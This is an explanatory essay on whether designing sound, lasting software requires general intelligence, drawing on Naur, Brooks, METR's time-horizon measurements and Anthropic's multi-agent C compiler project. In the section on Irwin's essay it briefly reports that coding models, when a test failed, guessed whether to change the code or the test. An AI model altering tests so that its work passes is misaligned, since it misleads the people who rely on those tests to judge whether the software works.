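# Does sound system engineering require general intelligence? The argument, the evidence, and the reliability of AI-produced software

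## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI models can now write large working programs, and engineers and researchers disagree about how much to trust them. One group argues that a software system stays correct, secure and changeable for years only if its designer can reason well about unfamiliar problems. They call that ability general intelligence, think current models lack it, and conclude that software from these models will be unreliable even if it passes its tests. A second group expects newer models to gain this ability. A third holds that checking makes software reliable, regardless of who wrote it.

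*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of test problems for coding models with the example of a command-line tool that searches source code. The first version handles Python files and finds text by exact match or by regular expression, a compact notation for patterns of characters. The second stage adds support for JavaScript and C++. At the third of five stages, the tool must also search by structure, for example to find every call to a certain function, whatever its arguments or line breaks. Regular expressions operate on characters, and a function call can run over several lines with other calls nested inside it. The tool therefore has to parse each file into a tree of grammatical parts and match patterns against the tree, which requires a new design from the ground up. The last two stages add automatic fixes and three more languages. A programmer who scatters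 Python-specific logic through the first version faces rewrites at the second stage and again at the fifth.

The trouble with the first version came from a decision about its structure. It had no bugs and did what the users had asked for, so a test of its output would have found nothing wrong. In *tl;dr*, Kang and Shaw (2024) distinguish programmers, who write code toward goals that someone else has set, from engineers, who are responsible for a system's design, structure and quality. System engineering in this sense means deciding what a system must do, dividing it into parts, defining how the parts interact, and keeping the whole working as needs change. A sound system does what its users need, fails rarely and safely, resists attack, and lets people change it without breaking it.

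A specification is a statement of what a program must do, in prose, tests or formal logic. A program can meet its specification and still be unsound, because the specification depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. Kang and Shaw give the example of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in 1993, killing two people and injuring 56. The software allowed reverse thrust only once the wheels were turning above a certain speed. Its designers assumed that a plane on the ground would meet that condition, but the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway and turned too slowly. Formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would not have helped if the specification contained the same assumption.

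An oracle is any way to check whether a program's output is right, such as a test suite or an older program to compare with. The old search tool can serve as an oracle for its replacement on plain-text searches, but not on structural searches, which it can't do. A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that worked before, such as when the replacement starts reporting wrong line numbers for searches that used to work. Engineers catch regressions by rerunning old tests, and Orlanski and colleagues do the same at every stage of their problems. Maintainability is how easily people can change and extend code correctly later. It is much harder to test because it depends on requests that nobody has made yet.

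### What coding agents can do in late 2026

A language model on its own produces text. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read, write, run and test code by itself. The model proposes an edit or a command, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step, until the work is finished or the budget runs out. The agent's performance depends partly on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, feedback and computing budget to get a model's best performance. A low score can result from poor elicitation as easily as from a weak model.

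The most widely cited measure of agents is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against those times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

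METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of that number. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and varied on the rest. The human times come from people with little knowledge of the project, so an engineer who knows the code well would need less time. Equal multiples of the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes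 to five hours.

With those cautions, measured horizons have risen steeply. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. By May 2026 METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. In November METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. So the strongest agents of late 2026 often finish self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

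The qualifier "self-contained" matters because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can work out, and the search tool's users supplied neither for the features they had not yet thought of. Results are weaker where success takes judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models are improving even there, with the best now rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

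Models show a similar shortfall on work inside organisations. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models some of the research group Epoch AI's regular jobs, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the group's standards for people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models also fell short of the standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times too long for Google's. These results don't measure system design directly, but they suggest that a model's success on long, tidy tasks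 is a poor guide to its performance on messier ones.

### Three senses of general intelligence

The oldest of the three definitions is about performance. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale capped at 1. The agent's intelligence is then

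Υ(π) = Σ V(π, μ) / 2^K(μ),

summed over all computable environments whose total reward stays within that cap, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments therefore count for most. Memory, planning and reasoning matter only through their effect on the score.

Under this definition, the claim that sound engineering requires general intelligence is hard to believe. Building a payroll system involves only a tiny fraction of all environments, so an agent could do badly in nearly all the others and still build a good system. The score is also a matter of degree, and the definition sets no threshold below which an agent lacks general intelligence.

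Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues against measuring intelligence by skill. Developers can get a system to perform well at any task they know in advance by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skill over a scope of tasks, after allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test departs from the practice. The last of these, generalization difficulty, is defined exactly, using the shortest program that does as well as possible in practice and the shortest that does well enough on the test. It is the share of the second program's information that the first does not supply, and is zero when the practice solution already works on the test.

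Chollet adds that the most compact solution to past situations discards whatever they did not require, and that being ready for future situations requires something more. Chollet was describing learning systems, but the description also fits the search tool well, since regular expressions were the neatest answer to the first request but a bad foundation for the third.

In this second sense, the claim is a substantive prediction that sound design will keep raising problems for which no amount of practice has prepared the designer. How often that happens is an empirical question, and it surely varies. Kang and Shaw place design work on a spectrum from routine (familiar problems, much reuse) to innovative (unfamiliar problems, new solutions), with most projects a mix, and they expect the innovative parts to resist automation longest. For the routine parts, skill gained through training might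 be enough. People are not fully general in this sense either. Chollet lists planning beyond a few years and problems that need a large working memory among the things humans do poorly, and designing a system that has to last for decades involves both.

The third sense is parity with human experts. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, counts a model as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it is as good as most experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer. In November 2026, Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there, but still well behind people on parts of many tasks. The definition doesn't cover dealing with other people, so a model could meet it and still engineer systems badly, because somebody has to talk to users to find out what they need.

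If general intelligence means whatever it takes to do open-ended work such as designing lasting systems, the claim is true by definition and tells us nothing about any model. If it means expert parity, only the converse is true by definition, since a model that matches experts at every task can engineer systems. It doesn't follow that a model that engineers systems well must also match experts in law or chemistry.

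Whether a model counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition considered, only the performance-based one supported the claim. Definitions based on skill acquisition and on psychological test profiles did not, and the economic ones gave no clear answer. One person did all the scoring, so the details are open to dispute, but the definitions differ in ways that make such a spread of answers expected. The argument about software is strongest when general intelligence has a meaning close to Chollet's, the ability to reason and learn well across unfamiliar problems.

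### The argument and its three readings

With that meaning in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Designing a sound system takes a certain kind of reasoning on the designer's part: judging what users need, anticipating how those needs may change, and seeing how a change to one part affects the others.
2. That reasoning is general. It is the ability people bring to unfamiliar problems in any field, and training on software alone will not supply it.
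3. Current AI models lack it.
4. Therefore the software they design has a ceiling on its reliability, and passing more tests does not raise the ceiling.

Many engineers find the first premise obvious. It goes back to Fred Brooks, who argued that the hard part of software is designing it, and Peter Naur, who held that programmers need a "theory" of a program, meaning knowledge of why it is built the way it is and how it can change.

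The second premise deserves more attention than it gets. If good design were a specialised skill, like chess, a model could acquire it without becoming general. Benchmarks weakly suggest that engineering skill doesn't always track overall ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall capability index, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. These gaps are too small to show much, and the underlying benchmarks test coding far more than design.

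The third premise can mean that language models cannot do some tasks at all, or only that they are too inefficient to be general in practice. People often confuse the two. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, a forum essay, illustrates the difference with insertion sort, a slow method of putting lists in order. Insertion sort can sort a list of any length, so a critic who says it will never handle a million items is wrong. But its running time grows with the square of the length, so it becomes impractical for long enough lists. Similarly, a sceptic may be wrong each time they call a particular task impossible for language models, and still be right that the models' inefficiency puts generality out of practical reach.

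People who accept all the premises believe that models of the present kind have a capability limit, meaning a shortfall that remains however much scale, training and elicitation improve. Their argument requires the third premise to stay true of later models of this kind, because a lack that disappears with next year's model limits only this year's software.

The second group sees a temporary gap that shrinks with newer models, better elicitation or more computing power within the present approach. Its members can accept that sound design takes general reasoning and that today's models have too little of it, but they expect the third premise to stop being true. Some would also reject the second premise, and expect training on engineering work to be enough for sound design.

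The third group rejects the words "on the designer's part". It holds that reliability comes from tests, reviews, proofs and experience in use, which work the same way regardless of how well the author reasoned. If so, a model's general intelligence matters much less than the quality of the oracle. The search tool is a difficult case for this view, because its first version would have passed every check that anyone knew to write.

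## The case that system design needs general intelligence

The main sources for the argument's first two premises date from the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to explain why skilled people so often produced software that was late, faulty and hard to change. Today's sceptics apply the same explanations to coding agents, though some explanations fit agents better than others.

### The theory of a program

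In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' minds, and that code and documents are by-products. One of his cases concerns a compiler, which translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run.

A team that Naur calls group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from A's. A gave B the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. B sent its proposed extensions to A for review. Several major proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's "power and simplicity". A's members saw this at once and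 suggested simple alternatives that fitted the existing structure.

The advice prevented the damage that time. Other programmers in B's organisation later took over the compiler without help from A. About ten years later, a member of A found that the original structure was still visible, but that many kinds of additions had made it "entirely ineffective".

Naur called the knowledge that A had and the others lacked a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the world each part of the code corresponds to and why the code is the way it is, and can respond sensibly to a request for a change. Doing so requires seeing how the change resembles what the program already does. Naur held that nobody can write down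 rules for recognising such resemblances, any more than for recognising faces, tunes or the tastes of wine. He came closest to demanding general intelligence when he wrote that deciding which parts of the world matter to a program takes "someone who understands the whole world".

The view explains why tests miss this kind of damage. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right output. Some of these extend the design and others are patches that don't fit it, and only a person with the theory can tell which is which. Naur held that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, although it may go on running for years. The death becomes visible when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the old program text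 and solve the problem afresh.

The compiler story is decent evidence that text and documents can fail to convey a design, but much weaker evidence that design needs general intelligence. Group B's programmers had general intelligence and were highly motivated, yet they still proposed bad patches because they didn't know this compiler well. Naur's other case concerns a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories, which its producer adapted to each site. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years, and they easily cleared up problems that defeated the programmers at individual sites, who had the documentation and full guidance on using the system. In both cases the difference came from long acquaintance with one program. Both are also anecdotes, from Naur's own experience or that of people he knew, in an essay where he complains that nobody had tested programming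 methods with controlled experiments.

### Deciding what to build

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which lie in working out the design, and accidental ones, which lie in expressing that design in code and getting it to run. He described the design as "a construct of interlocking concepts". If a fraction *a* of all effort is accidental, removing all of it makes the job 1/(1 − *a*) times faster, so a tenfold gain is possible only if *a* is at least 0.9. Brooks doubted that it was still so high, because better languages and faster machines had already removed the worst of the accidental work.

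Brooks gave several reasons why the rest would stay hard. The parts of a program interact, so complexity grows faster than size. Successful software has to change, because users think of new things to do with it. Software has no natural shape that an engineer could draw the way an architect draws a floor plan. It also has to conform to other systems and to human institutions. Brooks contrasted this with physics, where researchers can hope to find simple laws under the complexity. The rules that software has to follow are arbitrary, and different people made them at different times. An engineer can't deduce from first principles how a particular payroll office treats unpaid leave, so someone has to find out.

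Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build. Clients usually don't know what they want, and he believed they couldn't specify a modern product completely and correctly until they had tried some versions of it.

Brooks expected little from AI speech recognition, because the hard thing about software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". He hoped for somewhat more from expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, but mainly as a way to give beginners the experience of the best programmers. His objection applies to any tool that only helps express a design, so it doesn't rule out a machine that helps decide on one. His own remedies also included quick prototypes, which take much less work with coding agents. The essay is persuasive that deciding what to build is the hard part, but it doesn't show that only people can do it.

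Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who worked on an experimental programming assistant at MIT, came closer to a claim about general intelligence. Their *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992) restates an argument they first published in 1988 against the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming. In that description, a user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement, and a machine with only programming knowledge turns it into an efficient program.

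Rich and Waters replied that people can be brief only with someone who already knows the subject. A manager can ask for a new accounting system in one sentence because an accountant then works out the detailed requirements, an analyst who knows both fields turns them into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. A machine that replaces everyone after the manager has to know accounting. To do the same for any user, it has to be an expert in every field, which Rich and Waters called "superhuman performance".

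They also argued that no requirement is ever complete, using the example of a cash machine. A user might specify that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount. This leaves out what the machine compares the password with, how the bank protects those records from its own staff, and what happens if the line to the central computer fails. Every answer raises further questions. The builder therefore has to try in good faith to satisfy the spirit of the request, and to keep talking to the user as the user's ideas change.

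A machine needs expertise in every field only if it has to serve every user. Rich and Waters accepted that fully automatic programming was already feasible in a narrow enough field. No human engineer is an expert in everything either, which is why the company in their example spreads the knowledge over several people. In 1992 Rich and Waters thought that conversation in ordinary language was far beyond the machines of the time, but current AI models converse fluently and know a good deal about accounting, banking and most other well-documented subjects.

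System design requires good faith and dialogue, but also expertise in new domains, which is harder. *Automated Software Engineering*, an Aalto University course text, summarises the 1988 article as saying that designers need expertise even in domains "that have not yet been invented". A model can't have learned such domains from old text, so it would have to learn them on the job, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

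### The argument applied to language models

*No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026), an essay by a programmer with more than two decades of experience, restates the point about incomplete requirements in terms of information theory. A model asked for a login page will produce a typical one. If the request specifies a blue button, the model still has to pick the shade. If the request calls for a second proof of identity, the model has to choose among hardware keys, fingerprints, text messages and emailed codes. It might also be better to drop the password and rely on the emailed code alone.

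The essay appeals to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who proved that lossless compression has a limit. A short request can't pin down a design that contains more information than the request and the parties' shared conventions supply. In symbols, let D be the design that the client would choose after thinking everything through, and R the request. The uncertainty that remains is

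H(D | R) = H(D) − I(D; R),

where H(D) is the uncertainty about the design beforehand, in bits, and I(D; R) is the information that the request carries about it. Suppose that a request leaves open just 20 independent yes-or-no decisions, each evenly balanced. Then 20 bits are missing, and a designer who guesses will get every decision right about once in a million attempts. The missing bits have to come from further questions, tests, conventions or knowledge of the client's situation.

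Conventions settle many of the design decisions in common kinds of software. The essay argues that they settle fewer as software becomes more important, because requirements grow faster than use. An outage matters little on a site with a hundred visitors a day, but a profitable site with ten million daily users needs security, guaranteed uptime, compliance with the laws of many countries, and support for old code that some customers still depend on. Telling a model to build a secure system and "make no mistake" adds almost no information about these requirements. The reasons behind existing code are often missing too. An engineer may choose the slower of two operating-system calls because some customers run an old version of Linux, and leave no comment explaining the choice. Where a detailed test suite already exists, it can supply much of the missing information, and the essay offers this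 as the main reason Claude models could write a working C compiler.

Its author also doubts that leaving the open decisions to a model saves effort. The author roughly estimates that thinking a change through takes 6 units of effort, writing it takes 3, and reading someone else's code takes 10. Delegation cuts thinking and writing to 1 each, but reviewing poor code whose purpose is unclear can take 20. These figures are one person's impressions, and they would change if reviewers came to trust the code more.

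The point about information is correct, but it also applies to people. A human engineer who gets a one-line request for a login page has to guess or ask too. Most clients would accept any of many designs, so nobody has to recover D exactly. The designer needs good default choices and a sense of which questions are worth asking, and the information argument can't show that a model lacks either.

Kang and Shaw offer a reason to think that models would lack design judgment. They describe engineering as making decisions with limited time, knowledge and resources, usually by trading one quality against another, such as speed against security. The finished product doesn't show which alternatives the engineers rejected or why, and that knowledge is often lost when they leave. So models have plenty of code to learn from, but there aren't "zillions of pages of similar stuff written down" for design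 judgment. Kang and Shaw also cite a study by the US National Academies in which bugs in the code caused only 3% of software accidents, and poor understanding of requirements and usability problems caused the rest. If that is even roughly right, judgment about the world matters more to safety than coding skill does. But the shortage of training material doesn't have to last, because companies can record the reasons for their decisions and AI developers can train models on how designs turned out.

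Conrad Irwin gave a different diagnosis in *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software*, an essay that the code-editor company Zed published in August 2025. Irwin, who had interviewed many engineers, wrote that the good ones repeatedly form a mental model of the requirements, write code, form a mental model of what the code actually does, and compare the two models to correct either the code or the requirements. Irwin wrote that language models could write code and fix a problem once somebody had identified it, but couldn't keep both mental models clear enough to compare them. They assumed that their code worked. When a test failed, they guessed whether to change the code or the test, and sometimes they deleted everything and started again.

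Nielsen writes in *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It'll Fix Everything* that people using a language model keep adding text to its context in the hope that it will eventually produce a solution, whereas people working alone revise or simplify their own picture of the problem until they see one.

Irwin was describing the models of mid-2025 and called their problems "hopefully not insurmountable," but expected the solution to require a change in how developers build models. A later post, Zed's *We're Not Building AI Features for the Money*, says that "to a great extent" models still can't build software. Its author reports that relying too much on agents in one project produced code that seemed correct but failed as soon as the programmers built on it. The author also finds that models write tests and identify edge cases about as well as a person. Naur's view would predict this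 pattern, but it is one company's experience.

Some programmers go further and say that no language model could ever do the work. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, calls it "impossible" for a model to have a theory in Ryle's sense. Dave argues that people build theories by doing the work, while models take in only the text that the work leaves behind, which doesn't contain the theory. This is out of date as a description of coding agents. An agent writes code, runs it and revises it when it fails, and developers now train models on such attempts as well as on text. Naur also thought that newcomers could acquire a program's theory by working on the program alongside people who already had the theory.

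*The Fundamental Misunderstanding Fueling the AI Coding Hype*, by a developer with eight years of experience, calls models "ontologically incapable" of replacing developers. Following Naur's list of what a theory enables, it argues that models don't consistently do what users need, don't justify their decisions with a stable account of the system, and add duplicate code where existing facilities would do. These complaints are reasonable, and researchers can measure the last one. But the essay also says its argument would still hold with "low-skill contractor" in place of the AI agent. Since contractors can learn, an argument that applies equally to them is about what happens when anybody changes a program without understanding it. It doesn't establish a limit on what a model could come to understand.

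### Other routes to the same ability

All these authors argue that because people design software by understanding, anything that designs software must understand. That kind of inference failed in the well-known case of chess. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled the passage when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was in the news, and remembered finding it far-fetched even in 1979. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

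So we can't safely assume that a task needs general intelligence just because people use theirs to do it. But chess suits a machine in ways that system design doesn't. The rules are complete and never change, the whole position is on the board, a program can play out a line of moves to see where it leads, and the result is beyond dispute. The designer of the search tool in *SlopCodeBench* had no way to work out in advance what the users' third request would be. Deep Blue's success therefore gives little reason to expect that search alone would produce a sound design.

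Naur's examples cast more doubt on his conclusion than chess does. He chose faces and tunes as resemblances that nobody can reduce to rules. He may have been right about that, but phones now recognise both, using software that learned from examples without anyone stating the criteria. Naur was arguing against the idea that programming consists of following rules, and in 1985 machines mostly followed rules that somebody had written down. His argument gives no reason to think a trained system can't notice that a new demand resembles something a program already does.

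### Theories rebuilt at every session

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the programmer Sean Goedecke accepts Naur's account of programming but rejects the conclusion others draw from it. He points out that an agent's logs are full of theory-building. The agent forms a hypothesis about how the system works, tries to confirm it, adjusts it and repeats. When Goedecke debugs a large program in parallel with several agents, an agent sometimes finds the fault first, and he can't believe it could do this in a million lines of code without some theory of how they work. He also mentions less flattering explanations, such as that an agent could be matching the program to similar ones in its training data, or building local theories that work as long as nobody stacks too many of them.

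Goedecke thinks the bigger problem is memory. An agent normally starts each session knowing nothing about the program except what it can read, so it is always in the position of a new team with only the text. Naur thought that position hopeless. Goedecke thinks Naur exaggerated, at least for large programs, but agrees that it is difficult.

Whether a rebuilt theory is good enough depends on what the next change requires. Code is a good record of what a program does, and an agent can read it in minutes and run it to check, so the labour that made revival so unattractive to Naur matters less. But an agent can't recover from the code a reason that nobody wrote down, such as the need to support the customers with the old version of Linux. An agent that finds the slower call may well replace it with the faster one, and every test will pass unless someone thought to test on the old system. Notes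 help when they record such reasons. Longer contexts, or models that can update their own weights as they work, would let an agent keep what it learned in earlier sessions, but they wouldn't supply reasons it was never given.

Goedecke's working habits suggest that rebuilt theories were often not good enough, at least for models up to about GPT-5.4, a predecessor of the GPT-6 models. He rejected roughly 80% of the agents' output because it didn't match his understanding of the system, and only half of the rest became proposed changes. On that account, the program's design stayed coherent because a person remembered it.

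People forget too, and teams change. Kang and Shaw mention the widespread belief that a system becomes much harder to maintain after an engineer who knows it well leaves. The fair comparison for an agent is an ordinary team with normal turnover, rather than group A at its best.

### Real theories and apparent ones

Dave concedes that models can seem to have a theory but calls this an illusion. This claim is hard to test because Naur and Ryle defined a theory by what its holder can do. Suppose a model could explain a program, justify its design, answer questions about it and change it well. If critics still said that it only appeared to have a theory, no behaviour could count as evidence against them. They might be right about the nature of minds, but their claim would predict nothing about software. Goedecke takes the practical view that if a model tests hypotheses and answers questions correctly,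 it doesn't matter whether its theory is "real" or a synthetic equivalent.

A related, testable claim is that models will explain a design well but fail at other tasks that require understanding it. An engineer who understands a design uses the same knowledge to explain it and to change it. A model that had only learned to produce plausible explanations might describe a program's structure fluently and then add a patch that contradicts the description, or abandon a correct justification as soon as a user objected. An examiner could ask a model what would break if a certain module were removed, then remove it and compare the result with the answer. Deleting code is a demanding test in general, since whoever does it has to know why each line is there. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* reports that, as of March 2026, its author had never seen a model that was good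 at removing code without breaking things.

At least one of Naur's followers accepts a standard of this kind. A commentary on his essay, also titled *Programming as Theory Building*, calls model output "instantly dead code" because nobody holds the theory behind it. Yet the commentary allows that models could do an average programmer's job if they became able to answer questions about their code, explain its design and change it consistently, which it considers a very long way off.

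If a model did well on a familiar kind of program, that wouldn't settle whether system design requires general intelligence. Its training data may contain hundreds of similar programs, along with people's explanations of them, and the model could do well by adapting those.

### General intelligence and acquired performance

Researchers and forecasters who debate the pace of AI progress separate general intelligence from performance, much as Chollet separates intelligence from skill. In people the two go together, because a person has limited time and memory and must be good at learning unfamiliar things to perform well in several demanding fields. Machines can acquire performance in other ways. Chess programs get it from search. Language models get much of theirs by imitating the writing of people who needed general intelligence to acquire their skills, and they gain more from training on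 tasks with checkable answers. A model could therefore perform well across an enormous range of subjects and still have little general intelligence.

A related version borrows psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is stored knowledge and practised methods, and fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about new problems. On this view, models have a lot of crystallised intelligence and less fluid intelligence, and observers who judge them by human standards overestimate them. People disagree about how much this explains. Some expect that people who had only done day-long projects would soon work out how to manage a year-long one, and that models wouldn't. Others reply that people also do badly at long projects until they have practised, and that models just haven't had practice at that length.

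A client who wants an ordinary login page has no reason to care how a model acquired its skill. That matters only when a design is so different from past ones that imitation stops helping, and it is hard to predict when that will happen. The essay that makes the information argument imagines a login page that admits only people who can perform the moonwalk on camera. Its author hadn't tried it but guessed that a model could build one by connecting existing motion-recognition software to ordinary login code, and admitted that engineers combine existing parts every day. Since a new system can be made entirely of familiar parts, skill acquired by imitation may be enough for many new systems.

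### The version that survives

None of these texts gives a good reason to think that current kinds of models have a permanent limit, but together they support a weaker claim about degree. Designing a long-lived system keeps raising decisions that the request, the code, the tests and common practice don't settle. Making those decisions well takes knowledge of the particular situation and the ability to reason about it. Skill acquired from past designs helps less the more the situation differs from them. While models depend mainly on such skill, and forget most of what they learn from one session to the next, the systems they design will be less sound than their test results suggest, especially when those systems are unusual or have to last.

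This version makes testable predictions. An agent should do clearly worse on an unusual system than on a conventional one of the same size with equally good tests. Over a series of unforeseen changes, it should do what group B did and add new code where existing facilities would have sufficed. Each change would then take more work than the last, even while the tests kept passing. Experiments on how agent-written code decays can test this last prediction.

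Giving an agent good records of its reasons from one session to the next could show whether it struggles mainly because it forgets or because it reasons poorly about unfamiliar problems. If forgetting is the main cause, the records should restore most of the lost performance on both the conventional system and the unusual one. If poor reasoning is the cause, they should help with the conventional system but leave most of the gap on the unusual one.

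The claim that system design needs general intelligence would be wrong if AI agents could keep unfamiliar systems sound through many unforeseen changes without help from anyone who understood those systems. A trial of this needs a control group of human engineers with the same documents and nobody to ask, because the programmers who ruined the compiler Naur described did so despite having general intelligence.

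## The case that the shortfall is temporary

If agents design badly because they lean on familiar examples and forget what they learned in earlier sessions, better training and better memory might be enough to fix the problem. People who call the shortfall temporary think this is already happening. They point to models that practise on long programming tasks, keep more of a project in view, write notes for later sessions and work in teams. They also cite large projects that one model failed to finish and a successor completed a few months later.

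### Practice, memory and notes

Once a language model has learned to imitate text, reinforcement learning gives it practice. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In one common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and training weights each attempt by its advantage,

A_i = R_i − R̄,

where R_i is the score of attempt i and R̄ is the average over all the attempts. Choices from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and choices from attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. If every attempt scores zero, every advantage is zero too, and the model learns nothing.

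Long projects are therefore hard to learn from if the only score is a pass or fail at the end. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Vetto argues that such tasks suit reinforcement learning because each comes with many automatic tests. An agent whose program passes 300 tests can get a higher reward than one whose program passes 200, but the agent still has to fit all the behaviour into one working program.

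Practice of this kind could supply some of the design judgment that Kang and Shaw thought models couldn't get from text. An agent that picks a poor structure early in a long task will have trouble later in the task and score lower. But the reward doesn't reflect what happens after the task ends, so a clean design and a pile of patches earn the same reward if they pass the same tests. To teach maintainability, developers would have to score an early design by how well the agent handles later requests, as the stages of *SlopCodeBench* make possible. The method allows this, though it makes each attempt longer and more expensive.

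A model's context, the text it can take into account at once, limits how much of a project it can process at a time. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the limit for Claude Fable 5 as 1 million tokens, or short pieces of text. A line of code takes very roughly ten tokens, so the model could hold about 100,000 lines if it read nothing else. For longer jobs, agents use compaction, which replaces the older part of a session with a summary.

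Summaries lose detail, so agents also keep notes in files. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, it reported a test of such notes on the card-based video game Slay the Spire. Access to saved files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's. Newer models therefore seem to be better at using notes. A card game is much simpler than a payroll system, though, and notes help only if the model correctly predicts which details it will need in a later session.

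### A C compiler by 16 agents

Anthropic tried notes and teamwork together on a much larger job in February 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, the main language of the Linux operating system. They produced 100,000 lines of code in Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the system, for three processor families.

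Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in an isolated environment. To claim a job, it put a small text file in a shared folder so that no other agent would take it. When it finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file, and a fresh session began with no memory of the last. No agent was in charge, and each one usually picked the next most obvious problem. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress files for later sessions. When stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of the approaches that had failed.

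Some agents had special roles. One merged duplicate code, since models often write code that a program already contains. Another criticised the design as a Rust developer would and restructured the code. Others worked on documentation, the compiler's own performance and the efficiency of the code it produced.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback the agents received, because an agent will solve whatever problem its tests define. The approach stalled when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling the kernel is a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a reference. A test program randomly selected most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC and compiled the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in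 the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

The agents generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for every line of the finished compiler. Nearly all of these must have been reasoning, commands, and code that they later replaced.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series, and their results are the main evidence here that the shortfall is temporary. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that passes 99% of most test suites and compiles the databases SQLite and Postgres, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom.

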